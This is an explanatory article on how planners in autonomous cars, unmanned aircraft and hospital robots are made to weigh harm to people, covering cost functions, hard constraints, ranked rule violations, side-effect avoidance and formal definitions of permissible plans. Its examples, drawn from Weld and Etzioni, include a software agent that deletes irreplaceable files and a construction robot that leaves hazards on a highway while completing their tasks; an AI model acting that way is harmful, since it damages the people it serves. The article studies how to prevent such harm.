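# How planners in autonomous vehicles and hospital robots weigh harm to people

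## What does it mean for a planner to weigh harm?

A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions, or a path of motion, that reaches a goal. An autonomous car uses one to get past a parked van, and a hospital robot uses one to take a blood sample to the laboratory. For most of the field's history, researchers worked first on finding any plan that reached the goal, and then on finding efficient ones. Since 1994 some have also studied how a planner should choose when one of its plans might hurt somebody. Their proposals draw on moral philosophy and computer science, and range from a flat ban on harmful plans to formulas that divide risk between a car's passengers and a cyclist in front of it.

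Planning relies on prediction and search, according to Nau's lecture slides, *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025). The software needs a model that predicts what each action will do and a way to search the predicted results for a good one. A planner can therefore take something into account only if it appears in the model or in the rule for judging whether a result is good. People often write these models by hand, and Nau describes hand-written models as expensive and sensitive to their initial assumptions.

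A task planner chooses among named actions, such as picking up a box or opening a door, while a trajectory planner chooses a vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. One machine may need both kinds of planner. In Nau's example, a robot has to bring an object to another room. Its upper levels plan the errand, and its lower levels handle the route, the type of door and the grip on the door handle.

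### Planning an errand

Suppose a hospital robot has to take a medicine from the pharmacy, along a corridor, to a ward. A task planner represents this world as a set of facts, each true or false, such as that the robot is at the pharmacy, that it is holding the medicine, or that the ward has the medicine. A state is a complete list of which facts are true. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can act, and effects, which are the facts it changes. The robot can pick up the medicine only if it is where the medicine is, and afterwards the robot is holding the medicine. The goal is a condition on the final state, in this case that the ward has the medicine. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that the robot can carry out one after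 another and that ends in a state satisfying the goal. The plan for delivering the medicine has four steps: pick it up, drive to the corridor, drive to the ward, and hand it over.

The standard language for writing such models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Drew McDermott and colleagues developed it in 1998, mainly so that planners could compete on the same problems. A PDDL model comes in two parts. The planning domain gives the facts that the model can represent and the actions available, with what each requires and changes. A separate problem description gives the starting state and the goal. In simplified form, the robot's driving action might look like this:

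```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))
```

Nothing in those lines concerns people. The planner returns the same four steps even if a visitor with a walking frame is standing in the corridor, because the domain includes no fact for where visitors are and no effect showing that the robot may knock one over. A bumper sensor might still stop the robot, but it is a separate mechanism that the plan does not account for. Krarup and colleagues illustrate the same gap with the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired jewel thief finds that his care robot does not distinguish legal from criminal acts and enlists it for burglaries.

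*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel) adds a utility function to the planning model. Facts and actions are enough to predict what will happen, but to judge a plan morally, the modeller must also give every fact and every action a number: negative for bad, zero for indifferent, and positive for good. The modeller may rate an action as harmless and its result as terrible. The paper allows this deliberately because some moral theories judge acts separately from their results.

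Suppose the designer now adds the fact "visitor hurt" as an effect of driving through an occupied corridor. The designer still has to decide how the planner should treat that fact. One option is a hard constraint, a condition that a plan must never break, whatever the benefit. The planner discards every plan in which the visitor gets hurt. If the corridor is the only way to the ward and the visitor doesn't move, the planner finds no plan and the medicine does not arrive.

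The other option is a soft goal, a condition the planner tries to meet but may give up, losing the value assigned to it. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) defines the utility of a plan as the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. Suppose a robot's direct route costs 4 but runs into a visitor, a detour by the service lift costs 9 and avoids the visitor, and "visitor unhurt" is a soft goal worth 3. The direct route achieves no soft goal and scores −4. The detour scores 3 − 9 = −6, so the planner chooses the direct route and the robot hits the visitor. If the soft goal is worth 6 instead, the detour scores −3 and the planner chooses it. The planner works correctly in both cases, and its choice changes only because a person assigned a different value to the soft goal.

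Keyder and Geffner also proved that a planner needs no special machinery to handle soft goals. Their method replaces each soft goal with a compulsory dummy goal. A "collect" action meets the dummy goal at zero cost if the condition holds at the end, and otherwise a "forgo" action meets it at a cost equal to the value of the soft goal. With "visitor unhurt" worth 6, the direct route now costs 4 + 6 = 10 against 9 for the detour, so any planner that minimises cost will pick the detour. Penalties for conditions to avoid can be converted in a similar way. On 110 competition problems, a standard cost-minimising planner given the converted versions found the best plan almost three times as often as the best of the planners built for soft goals. An ordinary task planner can therefore take harm into account with existing algorithms, but someone has to specify the harm and assign it a cost, and both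 are hard to do.

### Planning a path

A car coming up behind a cyclist could follow at many different distances or pull out at many different angles, so trajectory planners commonly sample from the possible paths. The planner generates many candidates, discards the unusable ones, scores the rest and selects the best for the car to drive, then starts again a moment later. In *RACP* (2024), a paper on planning around uncertain predictions, the candidates combine holding speed, accelerating or yielding with keeping the lane, changing lane or nudging sideways within it. Hard constraints remove paths that the car could not physically follow and those that would hit something. As an example of how often the cycle repeats, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a drone whose trajectory planner runs about ten times a second.

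The planner scores each candidate with a cost function, a formula that gives it a number, and chooses the candidate with the lowest number. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) distinguishes mobility, safety and comfort as the aims that such a function trades off. The paper measures safety by risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm ranges from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm.

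In an invented example, overtaking a cyclist carries a risk of 0.001, while staying behind carries a risk of 0.00002 and loses 20 seconds. The planner scores each option by adding the seconds lost to the risk times a weight, with lower scores being better.

| Weight on risk | Cost of overtaking | Cost of staying behind | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 20.2 | Overtake |
| 50,000 | 50 | 21 | Stay behind |

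The planner's choice changes at a weight of roughly 20,000. That figure is a judgement about how much of a cyclist's safety to give up to save 20 seconds, and it doesn't follow from physics or the rules of the road. It may sit in a configuration file where nobody has described it as that kind of judgement.

The designer also decides whose harm goes into the formula. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a body of motion-planning work in which risk means potential harm to the automated vehicle itself. Under that definition, a crash that kills a cyclist but only dents the vehicle's bumper could count as minor.

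Geisslinger and colleagues' planner sorts candidate paths into four validity levels before comparing their weighted scores. A path whose risk exceeds a set maximum cannot reach the top level. The planner then takes the path with the lowest score from the highest level that contains any paths. If overtaking breaks the limit and staying behind does not, the car stays behind, however many seconds it loses. This is a lexicographic order, in which a lower priority counts only when all higher priorities are tied, just as the second letter matters in a dictionary only between words that share the first.

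A ranking of this kind differs from a hard constraint when every option is bad. A planner that deletes risky paths may have none left, and this does happen. In *Waypoints Matter*, Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra (2026) ran a sampling planner on five road maps, looking 60 metres ahead with 4,000 candidate paths per request. With evenly spaced target points, only about 400 to 700 candidates were valid on average. Several hundred starting positions, many with the car deliberately pointed slightly the wrong way, yielded no valid path. In such a case, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner would drop to the next level and choose by risk alone, ignoring speed and comfort until it finds a valid path.

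### When results are uncertain

The medicine robot's model assumed that each action has one predictable result. Most real environments violate the assumptions of classical planning, and the University of Maryland's *Acting, Planning, and Learning* slides call the resulting errors "OK if they're infrequent and don't have severe consequences". Running over a patient's foot is a severe consequence. A common remedy is the Markov decision process, which models each action as leading to several possible states with known probabilities. Braking on a wet floor might stop the robot in time with probability 0.99 and bring it into contact with the visitor with probability 0.01. The solution is a policy, which gives an action for each state the robot might end up in. Gammelli and colleagues score a policy by its expected cost, the average cost of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A one-in-a-thousand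 chance of a cost of 1,000 therefore counts the same as a certain cost of 1. Other measures include a policy's worst case.

### Implicit and explicit ethics

Engineers were building machines that avoid hurting people long before anyone proposed an ethical planner. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher Moor calls such machines implicit ethical agents, because their designers have built ethical considerations into them, usually as safety or security features. Moor's examples are devices that warn pilots when another plane is on a collision path and cash machines that check the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent itself applies general principles to the situation at hand and can resolve conflicts between those principles.

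A car weighs harm implicitly if its engineers considered the risk of injury and fixed a minimum gap of 1.5 metres to any cyclist. The car itself only measures distance. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that an urban speed limit similarly contains a judgement about how much risk is acceptable for the sake of traffic flow. Learned systems can be even less explicit. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards models that map sensor data directly to actions, with no clearly separate planner. The room such a car leaves a cyclist may depend on its training rather than on a specific line of code.

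Moor (2007) concedes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference between explicit reasoning and other behavior may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Cost functions are a good example. A weight of 50,000 on risk makes the planner compare options by the harm they might do, which a fixed gap does not. But nobody could learn from the weight why the cyclist's risk should count for that much. Reasoning becomes explicit, in the sense that matters for planners, when the software compares its options by a stated principle that others can dispute.

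The usual argument for having a planner weigh harm is that fixed rules, though simpler to build and check, fit badly when circumstances change. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) gives the example of a car that could take an unauthorised shortcut. The car might be justified in taking it if the passenger urgently needs a doctor, but should probably avoid it on a leisure trip. Concern for the passenger's good leads to different actions in the two cases. The paper also reports that existing planning tools offer little support for this kind of reasoning. Moor thinks that stopping at implicit agents is settling for too little, but he also raises probably the most serious objection to going further, that ethics depends heavily on common sense and computers work best in well-defined domains.

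The principles come from moral philosophy, and Lindner and colleagues state the main ones in a form that suits planning. Utilitarianism requires the option with the best overall outcome, whoever or whatever brings it about. Deontology, in their narrow version, permits an action only if it is good or neutral in itself, whatever the outcome. The principle of double effect permits harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end if the good outweighs the harm, but not as the goal or as a means to that end. It also requires that the act be acceptable in itself and that the agent intend something good. The do-no-harm principle forbids a plan if leaving out some of its actions would prevent one of its bad outcomes.

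These principles can lead to different choices in the same corridor. Suppose the medicine is urgent, the visitor is in the way, and the robot has two plans. In the first, it squeezes past and hurts the visitor's ankle as it goes. In the second, it bumps the ankle so that the pain makes the visitor step aside. Both plans cause the same pain and take the same time. A utilitarian planner has no reason to prefer one over the other, and will accept either if the medicine does enough good and no gentler plan does as well. Under deontology, the answer depends on whether the designer marked bumping people as wrong in itself. Double effect can allow the first plan but never the second, because the second uses the pain to clear the way. The do-no-harm principle rules out both, since the visitor would have felt no pain if the robot had stayed where it was.

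## Can a planner simply be forbidden to cause harm?

A hard constraint against harming people is appealing because no benefit can outweigh it. Weld and Etzioni (1994) showed in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* how to build such constraints into an ordinary task planner. The title refers to the first law of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which forbids robots to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. In the paper's examples, agents do what their users asked, but in harmful ways. A construction robot fills a pothole and leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent, told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable documents that have no backup.

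Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function instead, but rejected the idea mainly because of the computation required. A planner searching for the best plan may have to examine every plan, while one that only has to satisfy its constraints can stop at the first acceptable plan. They acknowledge that constraints can express less than utility functions.

### Rules about disturbing and restoring

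Their stronger rule is dont-disturb, which covers conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them. The rule for the disk example looks like this in simplified form:

```
dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file) )
```

Here f stands for any file, so each file must either have a copy on tape or still exist on the disk. In general, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every object for which C is true in the starting state (W₀), C is still true after each action j (in state Wⱼ).

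The agent must therefore avoid creating new violations but need not correct old ones. If a rule protects the privacy of a user's files and one of them is already public, the agent can leave it public. The same definition is awkward when applied to people, because the rule "visitor unhurt" forbids a robot to injure a healthy visitor but not one who is already hurt, unless the model records each injury as a separate fact.

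Dont-disturb rules also can never contradict one another, because they are judged against the starting state and an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. As ordinary rules, "every door must be open" and "every door must be closed" cannot both hold. As dont-disturb rules, they only require the robot to leave open doors open and closed doors closed. No algorithm can always tell whether a set of ordinary rules is consistent. Dont-disturb rules can still easily conflict with the agent's goal, which it may not reach by doing nothing.

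The weaker rule, restore, lets the agent disturb something as long as it puts it back by the end of the plan. For example, an agent might decompress old mail files to search them and then compress them again. Formally, if C holds in W₀, it must hold in the final state unless the goal requires C to be false. If C is already false in W₀, the agent does not have to make it true.

Dont-disturb takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over restore. A medicine robot with these rules would fail to deliver the medicine rather than knock down a visitor, but it would leave a cupboard open if that were the only way to deliver it.

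### Repairing a dangerous plan

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with every dont-disturb rule and works out when the effect would break the rule. Deleting paper.tex, for example, breaks a rule if there is no copy on tape. If an effect could break a rule, the planner can repair the plan in four ways.

The planner can *disavow* the threat if the effect was already true at the start, since the action then adds no new violation. That doesn't help here, because paper.tex exists at the start. The planner can *confront* the threat if the harmful effect happens only under some condition, by ensuring that the condition is false when the agent acts. That fails too, because deleting a file removes it under all conditions. Confrontation would work for a robot whose driving hurts a visitor only if the visitor is in the corridor. The planner would add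 a subgoal that the corridor be empty, and might meet it by having the robot ask the visitor to move.

To *evade* the threat, the planner lets the effect happen but satisfies the rule another way, by adding a step that copies paper.tex to tape before the agent deletes it. If it finds no such step, it must *refuse* the action and look for another way to free space. If there is none, the agent turns down the user's request.

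Evasion makes the method much more useful than a filter that rejects dangerous plans, because the planner can often make a plan safe by adding steps. Evasion works for files because a backup is as good as the original. A broken ankle can't be replaced with a copy, so a planner protecting people will mostly have to rely on confrontation and refusal.

Each check is quick, and its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the rules. It is harder to predict how the checks change the total search time, because refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine but may make the planner search much deeper, or even forever.

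For restore rules, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds clean-up steps, abandoning any it cannot achieve. It may therefore choose a method that makes a permanent mess when a cleaner one was available. Weld and Etzioni found that this did not happen in the cases they investigated, and suggested that most actions on computers and in kitchens are easy to reverse. Injuries are often hard to reverse, so restore is a poor rule for harm to people.

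### What the ban assumes

The method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action has predictable effects. All three assumptions fail in a hospital corridor. If a visitor steps out of a doorway after the robot has made its plan, the robot may hit the visitor even though the plan satisfies every rule in the model. Once other people can act, comparing the outcome with the starting state also no longer shows who caused a change. The do-no-harm principle addresses this problem by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the robot's actions.

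A ban on harm is also difficult to apply when effects are uncertain. A car can hardly drive at all if any chance of a collision counts as a violation, but the rule prevents very little if it covers only collisions that are sure to happen. Somebody has to decide how likely a collision must be before the rule forbids an action, so the ban depends on the kind of judgement it seemed to avoid. Weld and Etzioni say that the most important open question is how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

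Later researchers have improved the search more than they have relaxed these assumptions. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study a condition that must be false throughout a plan. Their planner learns from its own search which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition, and abandons them early. In a large experiment, their techniques often did better than just discarding states in which the condition was true. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) instead changes the planning domain, making the fewest changes to its actions that will prevent any plan from reaching a flawed state. It may add preconditions or alter effects. Software can enforce a new precondition, but deleting "visitor hurt" from the effects of driving protects visitors only if engineers also change the robot so that its driving no longer hurts them.

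Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant when it prevents a person from harming herself, and they give the confirmation prompt before a user deletes all their files as a primitive example. They suggest that each rule could specify whether it covers the behaviour of the agent, a particular user, or everyone.

They also doubt that vigilance would work well, and they expect users to find it extremely annoying. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might undo their work or tidy up while they are still busy. An agent with incomplete information might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

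Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory later built robots with a limited form of vigilance. The robots simulate the movements of others nearby and can leave their own task to intercept someone heading into danger, as Dennis and Fisher (2018) describe in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. Simulation can predict a collision but is little help in judging when to interfere with a person's choices. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home robot whose owner smokes might confirm that the owner knows the dangers and not intervene after that.

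### When every plan breaks a rule

An aircraft low on fuel has to come down somewhere, even if its planner rejects every landing site. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) deals with such cases by treating ethical rules as constraints that an unmanned aircraft may break when its other options are worse, and proves that the aircraft's control program chooses accordingly.

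*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, tried the approach on three emergencies, drawing on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. The control program normally uses plans that programmers have written and checked against the rules of the air. If none applies, or the one it tried has failed, it requests new ones from a separate planner. Each new plan comes with a list of the rules it might break, and each rule has a rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations. When fuel runs low and the aircraft can't find a safe landing site, it has three options.

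| Landing site | Rules at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), collision with objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), damage to own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | Collision with people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The program compares the worst violations first, so no number of minor violations can outweigh a major one. The field with people has a rank 5 violation, so both other options are better. The road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4, but only that field has a rank 3 violation, so the aircraft lands on the road. If two plans broke different numbers of rules at the same rank, the program would prefer the one that broke fewer.

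The ranking reflects whether a plan might break a rule, but not how likely the breach is or how serious it would be. A field with one walker at its far edge therefore ranks the same as a crowded football pitch. The designers set the ranks separately for each phase of flight. When the brakes fail on a runway, hitting the runway lights has rank 2, hitting a person has rank 3 and hitting a crewed aircraft has rank 4, so the program turns the aircraft left, towards the lights. Dennis and Fisher later pointed out that both higher-ranked rules concern safety, and that researchers do not understand well what should count as a single ethical consideration.

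The researchers verified the program with model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a system to test whether a property always holds. In their test case, another aircraft approaches head-on and the right turn required by the rules of the air has already failed. The remaining plans are to turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing. In the model, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any point, and each plan could succeed or fail. The check confirmed that the program chose a plan that broke a rule only when every other plan still available broke one at least as serious. Verifying each property took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

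Larger models take far longer to verify. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, reports that verifying four properties took four days in the 2016 work. Nallur also objects that the method assumes a single context that the designers have foreseen, whereas an aircraft's context and the policies that apply to it will change during use. Dennis and colleagues had acknowledged that if two contexts overlap, their rankings may not show how a rule from one compares with a rule from the other, in which case the program can't determine which plan is better.

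The 2016 proof shows that the aircraft chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". It covers the choice between labelled plans but not the prediction of who might get hurt, so if the planner wrongly labels a crowded field as empty, the aircraft may land among the people there without contradicting the proof. In the earlier trials, the researchers used hard-coded substitutes for the planner, tailored to each scenario.

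Even with correct labels and reasoning, a planner can make a terrible choice if its rules are wrong. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that had to get people out during a fire at night. The designers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. They then applied the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad means to achieve a good end. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the software classed the lights as a bad means and ruled out the evacuation.

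Dennis and Fisher argue that developers therefore need to check both that the software applies its rules correctly and that the rules give the right answer in specific situations. For the smart home, the second check would be whether it evacuates people in every fire, day or night. For the aircraft, they checked different combinations of landing sites to confirm that it would use a public road only if no empty field was available. Such tests can expose a bad rule only in situations that somebody thought to include.

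### Avoiding side effects that nobody listed

Bans and rankings both require designers to list the harms in advance. Research on side effects instead assumes that any change the goal does not require may be unwelcome. In 2022, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues brought this idea to task planning in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. Their simplest method looks for the plan that leaves the fewest facts changed at the end, not counting changes the goal requires.

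The number of changes is a poor measure of harm. A robot that parks in a hospital's only lift changes few facts but may stop a porter from moving a patient. Klassen and colleagues therefore also measure how a plan affects others. A plan has a goal side effect if someone could have reached a goal before the robot acted but can't afterwards. It has a policy side effect if someone's existing way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if another way remains. The planner adds up these effects, and designers can give some goals more weight than others.

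In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, after which animals can't enter those squares. The direct route blocks three goals, because a beaver can't reach a tree or some wood and a raccoon can't reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. If it cleans the right ones, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a new path, so only one goal stays blocked. When the planner minimised changed facts instead, it reduced them from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals.

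The planner finds these plans by converting side effects into penalties, using Keyder and Geffner's method for soft goals. Protecting others' goals took much more computing because the planner also had to search for ways the others could still reach them. On the truck problem, planning time rose from 0.5 to 38 seconds.

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that weighs the number of facts a plan changes against the plan's ordinary cost. In the paper's example, two delivery plans cost the same, and the planner chooses the one that returns the truck to its starting place because it changes four facts instead of six. When the lower-cost plan is also more disruptive, the choice depends on the weight given to disruption.

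Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods still need a model that can represent the damage, such as a broken vase. The methods also assume that others act only after the robot has finished. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses harm that arises when several machines act at once. It divides a joint penalty among them so that each can plan separately. But a survey of the wider field, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), found that existing methods generally target side effects that are undesirable and significant but not safety-critical. A robot that might injure someone still needs explicit rules about injury.

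## When does a plan count as causing harm?

If a visitor is lying injured in the corridor after the medicine robot has passed, the robot may have knocked her down, or she may have fallen before it arrived. A planner must distinguish these cases to follow a rule against causing harm, and Weld and Etzioni's comparison with the starting state can't do that. In 2019, Lindner and colleagues formally defined the do-no-harm principle in a way that distinguishes the two cases, by comparing a plan with versions of it that leave out some of the actions.

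This definition applies to whole plans, because an action can look wrong on its own and still be part of a good plan. Suppose the robot has to wake a patient to give her medicine. Waking her makes things slightly worse, so a utilitarian planner that evaluated each action separately would forbid it, and she would never get the medicine. A planner that evaluates the whole plan can weigh the benefit of the medicine against the lost sleep.

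### The trolley problem as a planning task

In this model, the value of an outcome is the sum of the utilities the modeller assigned to the facts that are true in the final state. This sum excludes the utilities of actions, which only deontology and double effect use. The model also includes events that happen on their own at fixed times, so a plan can lead to harm after the agent has finished acting.

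Lindner and colleagues tested their definitions on two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment they trace to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the first version, a runaway tram is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The tram moves by itself, so at time 1 it enters the track the lever selects, and at time 2 it hits whoever is there. The goal is for the five to survive, so the bystander has to pull the lever at time 0.

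The one man's survival has a utility of 1 and his death −1. The survival of all five has a utility of 5 and their deaths −5. Everything else, including pulling, has a utility of 0.

- Pull the lever: 5 − 1 = 4
- Do nothing: −5 + 1 = −4

In the second version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a footbridge onto the track. Pushing him will kill him and save the five. The outcomes have the same values as before, 4 for pushing and −4 for doing nothing, but the act of pushing has a utility of −1. Many people judge the two cases very differently even though the numbers of deaths are the same.

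### Six definitions of a permissible plan

Deontology permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative utility. In the trolley problem, it therefore permits pulling the lever but not pushing the man off the bridge, because the modeller has already judged pushing somebody off a bridge to be wrong in itself and given it a negative utility.

Utilitarianism permits a plan if its final state, sₙ, is at least as good as every state s′ that the agent could have reached, or u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′). Since 4 is more than −4, the agent must act in both cases. The definition is very demanding because it covers states that have nothing to do with the agent's goal. For example, a robot that delivers medicine perfectly has still acted impermissibly if it could also have fetched another patient some water.

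The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if every bad fact in the final state would still be true no matter which of the plan's actions the agent left out. If the bystander doesn't pull the lever, the man on the side track lives, so the plan to pull it causes his death. Pushing fails for the same reason. Doing nothing always passes because there are no actions to leave out, so the principle permits it here even though five people die. How bad a harm is and how much good the plan does make no difference to whether the plan passes.

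The Asimovian principle also forbids harm through inaction. It allows a plan to end in a harm only if no available plan would have prevented that harm. The bystander could have saved the one man by doing nothing and the five by pulling the lever, so neither choice is permissible, and the same is true on the footbridge. Because the definition considers each harm separately and never weighs one against another, it leaves the agent with no permissible plan whenever preventing one harm means allowing another. Any plan that satisfies the Asimovian principle also satisfies do-no-harm, because a plan with some of its actions left out is itself an alternative plan.

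The do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits harm as a side effect but not as a means to the goal. To tell the two apart, the planner deletes the harm from the effects of the actions and checks whether the plan still reaches the goal. Suppose a tram is diverted onto a side track to save five people, and it kills a man there. The five would still be safe if he survived, so his death is only a side effect. Now suppose a big man is pushed off a bridge to stop the tram. If the push didn't leave him dead on the track, he would still be on the bridge and the tram would kill the five, so his death is a means and the principle forbids the push.

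The principle of double effect has five conditions:

1. No action in the plan is bad in itself.
2. The goal includes at least one good fact.
3. The goal includes no bad fact.
4. No bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
5. The final state has a total utility above zero.

Pulling the lever meets all five conditions of double effect, while pushing the man fails the first and fourth. The fifth condition is weaker than utilitarianism because it doesn't require the best available outcome. If another lever would stop the tram and save all six people, a planner following double effect could still send the tram into the one man.

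| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utilitarianism | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

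Doing nothing fails the principle of double effect because its outcome scores −4. It passes the do-no-instrumental-harm principle because the five die, so the agent achieves no goal that a harm could be a means to.

Three of the principles permit pulling the lever and forbid pushing the big man, as many people would. But this agreement depends partly on how the modeller described the man's fate. The model has a single fact, "dead on the track". If it had two facts, "on the track" and "dead", deleting only "dead" would leave a living man on the track, and in the model the tram would still stop. His death would no longer be a means to saving the five, so do-no-instrumental-harm would permit the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Double effect would still forbid the push, but only because the modeller gave pushing a negative utility.

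### Leaving out every combination of actions

Comparing a plan with doing nothing isn't enough to tell whether the plan causes harm. Suppose a hospital floor is wet, which is bad, and a robot mops it dry and then empties its bucket over it. The floor would also have been wet if the robot had done nothing, so the comparison misses the harm the robot did by wetting a dry floor.

| Actions the robot performs | Floor at the end |
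|---|---|
| Mops and empties the bucket | Wet |
| Only empties the bucket | Wet |
| Only mops | Dry |
| Neither | Wet |

The floor ends up wet whether the robot carries out the whole plan or does nothing. But it would have been dry if the robot had skipped only the second action, so do-no-harm forbids the plan. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rule would allow the plan, because the floor was already wet at the start.

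Leaving out one action at a time isn't enough either, so the planner has to try every combination. If a robot blocks a fire exit with a trolley and then with a crate, the exit stays blocked unless the robot leaves out both actions. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about means. If a candle and an electric light both illuminate a room, a planner can discover that seeing an object depends on the room being lit only by deleting both effects. Deleting every occurrence of an effect can also give the wrong answer. Two presses of a toggle switch leave a lamp as it was, so deleting both makes no difference, but deleting just one does.

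Leaving out one action may make later ones impossible, since a robot can't hand over medicine it never picked up. In the simulation, the robot waits instead of performing each omitted action, and skips any later action whose preconditions aren't met. Waiting keeps the rest of the plan in time with events such as the tram arriving.

An earlier definition of means, by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), relied on the order of the actions instead. It counted a fact as a means to an effect if an action before that effect required the fact. Lindner and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets hers afterwards, so the earlier definition wrongly counts Bob's wish as a means to Alice having tea. If the planner deletes Bob's wish, the robot skips him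 but still serves Alice, so the newer definition correctly counts his wish as a means only to his own tea.

A plan can satisfy do-no-harm but violate do-no-instrumental-harm. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an automatic event will cause a harm whatever the agent does, but the agent causes it first and relies on it to reach the goal. The agent can't prevent the harm by leaving out any action, so do-no-harm permits the plan. But the harm is a means to the goal, so do-no-instrumental-harm forbids the plan.

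### Harm that later disappears

Only the final state counts in these definitions. If a robot breaks a visitor's ankle and a later action in the plan heals it, "ankle broken" is false at the end and do-no-harm permits the plan. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rule would forbid the plan because the rule applies after every action. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the modeller can get the same result by adding a fact such as "ankle was broken at some point", which becomes true when the injury happens and stays true.

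The modeller has to decide which temporary harms to record permanently. If the brief pain of an injection is recorded, the do-no-harm principle will forbid the injection however much good it does. But if a broken ankle that later heals is not recorded, the planner may break someone's ankle when that is convenient. Utilitarian planning needs the same care, because suffering along the way affects the total only if the modeller carries it forward to the final state.

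### How hard is it to check a plan?

A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ combinations of actions to keep or leave out, so each extra action doubles the number. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this growth with a salad bar. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and a customer who judged one per second would need about 34 years to find the best. A plan with 30 actions has one more combination, because leaving out every action also counts.

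Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows in the worst case. For each principle, Lindner and colleagues classified the problem of checking whether a given plan is permissible.

| Principle | Class | What it means here |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Polynomial time | The planner reads through the plan once |
| Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete | A violation is easy to confirm once found, but there is no known fast way to rule out all violations |
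| Utilitarianism, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | Judging a plan is as hard as planning |

A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually treat such problems as manageable.

For a problem in co-NP, a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no" answer. Here, the evidence that a plan breaks the do-no-harm principle is a combination of actions that, if left out, would remove a harm, and the computer can confirm it with one simulation. There is no comparably short proof in general that a plan is permissible. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in its class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any co-NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists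 think none exists.

To prove that checking do-no-harm is this hard, Lindner and colleagues turned logic puzzles into plans. Each of a plan's first actions makes one statement in the puzzle true, and leaving out the action keeps that statement false. Choosing which actions to leave out therefore amounts to choosing an answer to the puzzle. The plan's harm is avoidable only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for harm would also be a fast way to solve the puzzles.

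PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding whether a goal is reachable is already PSPACE-complete in this kind of planning model. The Asimovian principle requires the planner to solve this problem for each harm in the final state, to check whether another plan would have prevented it.

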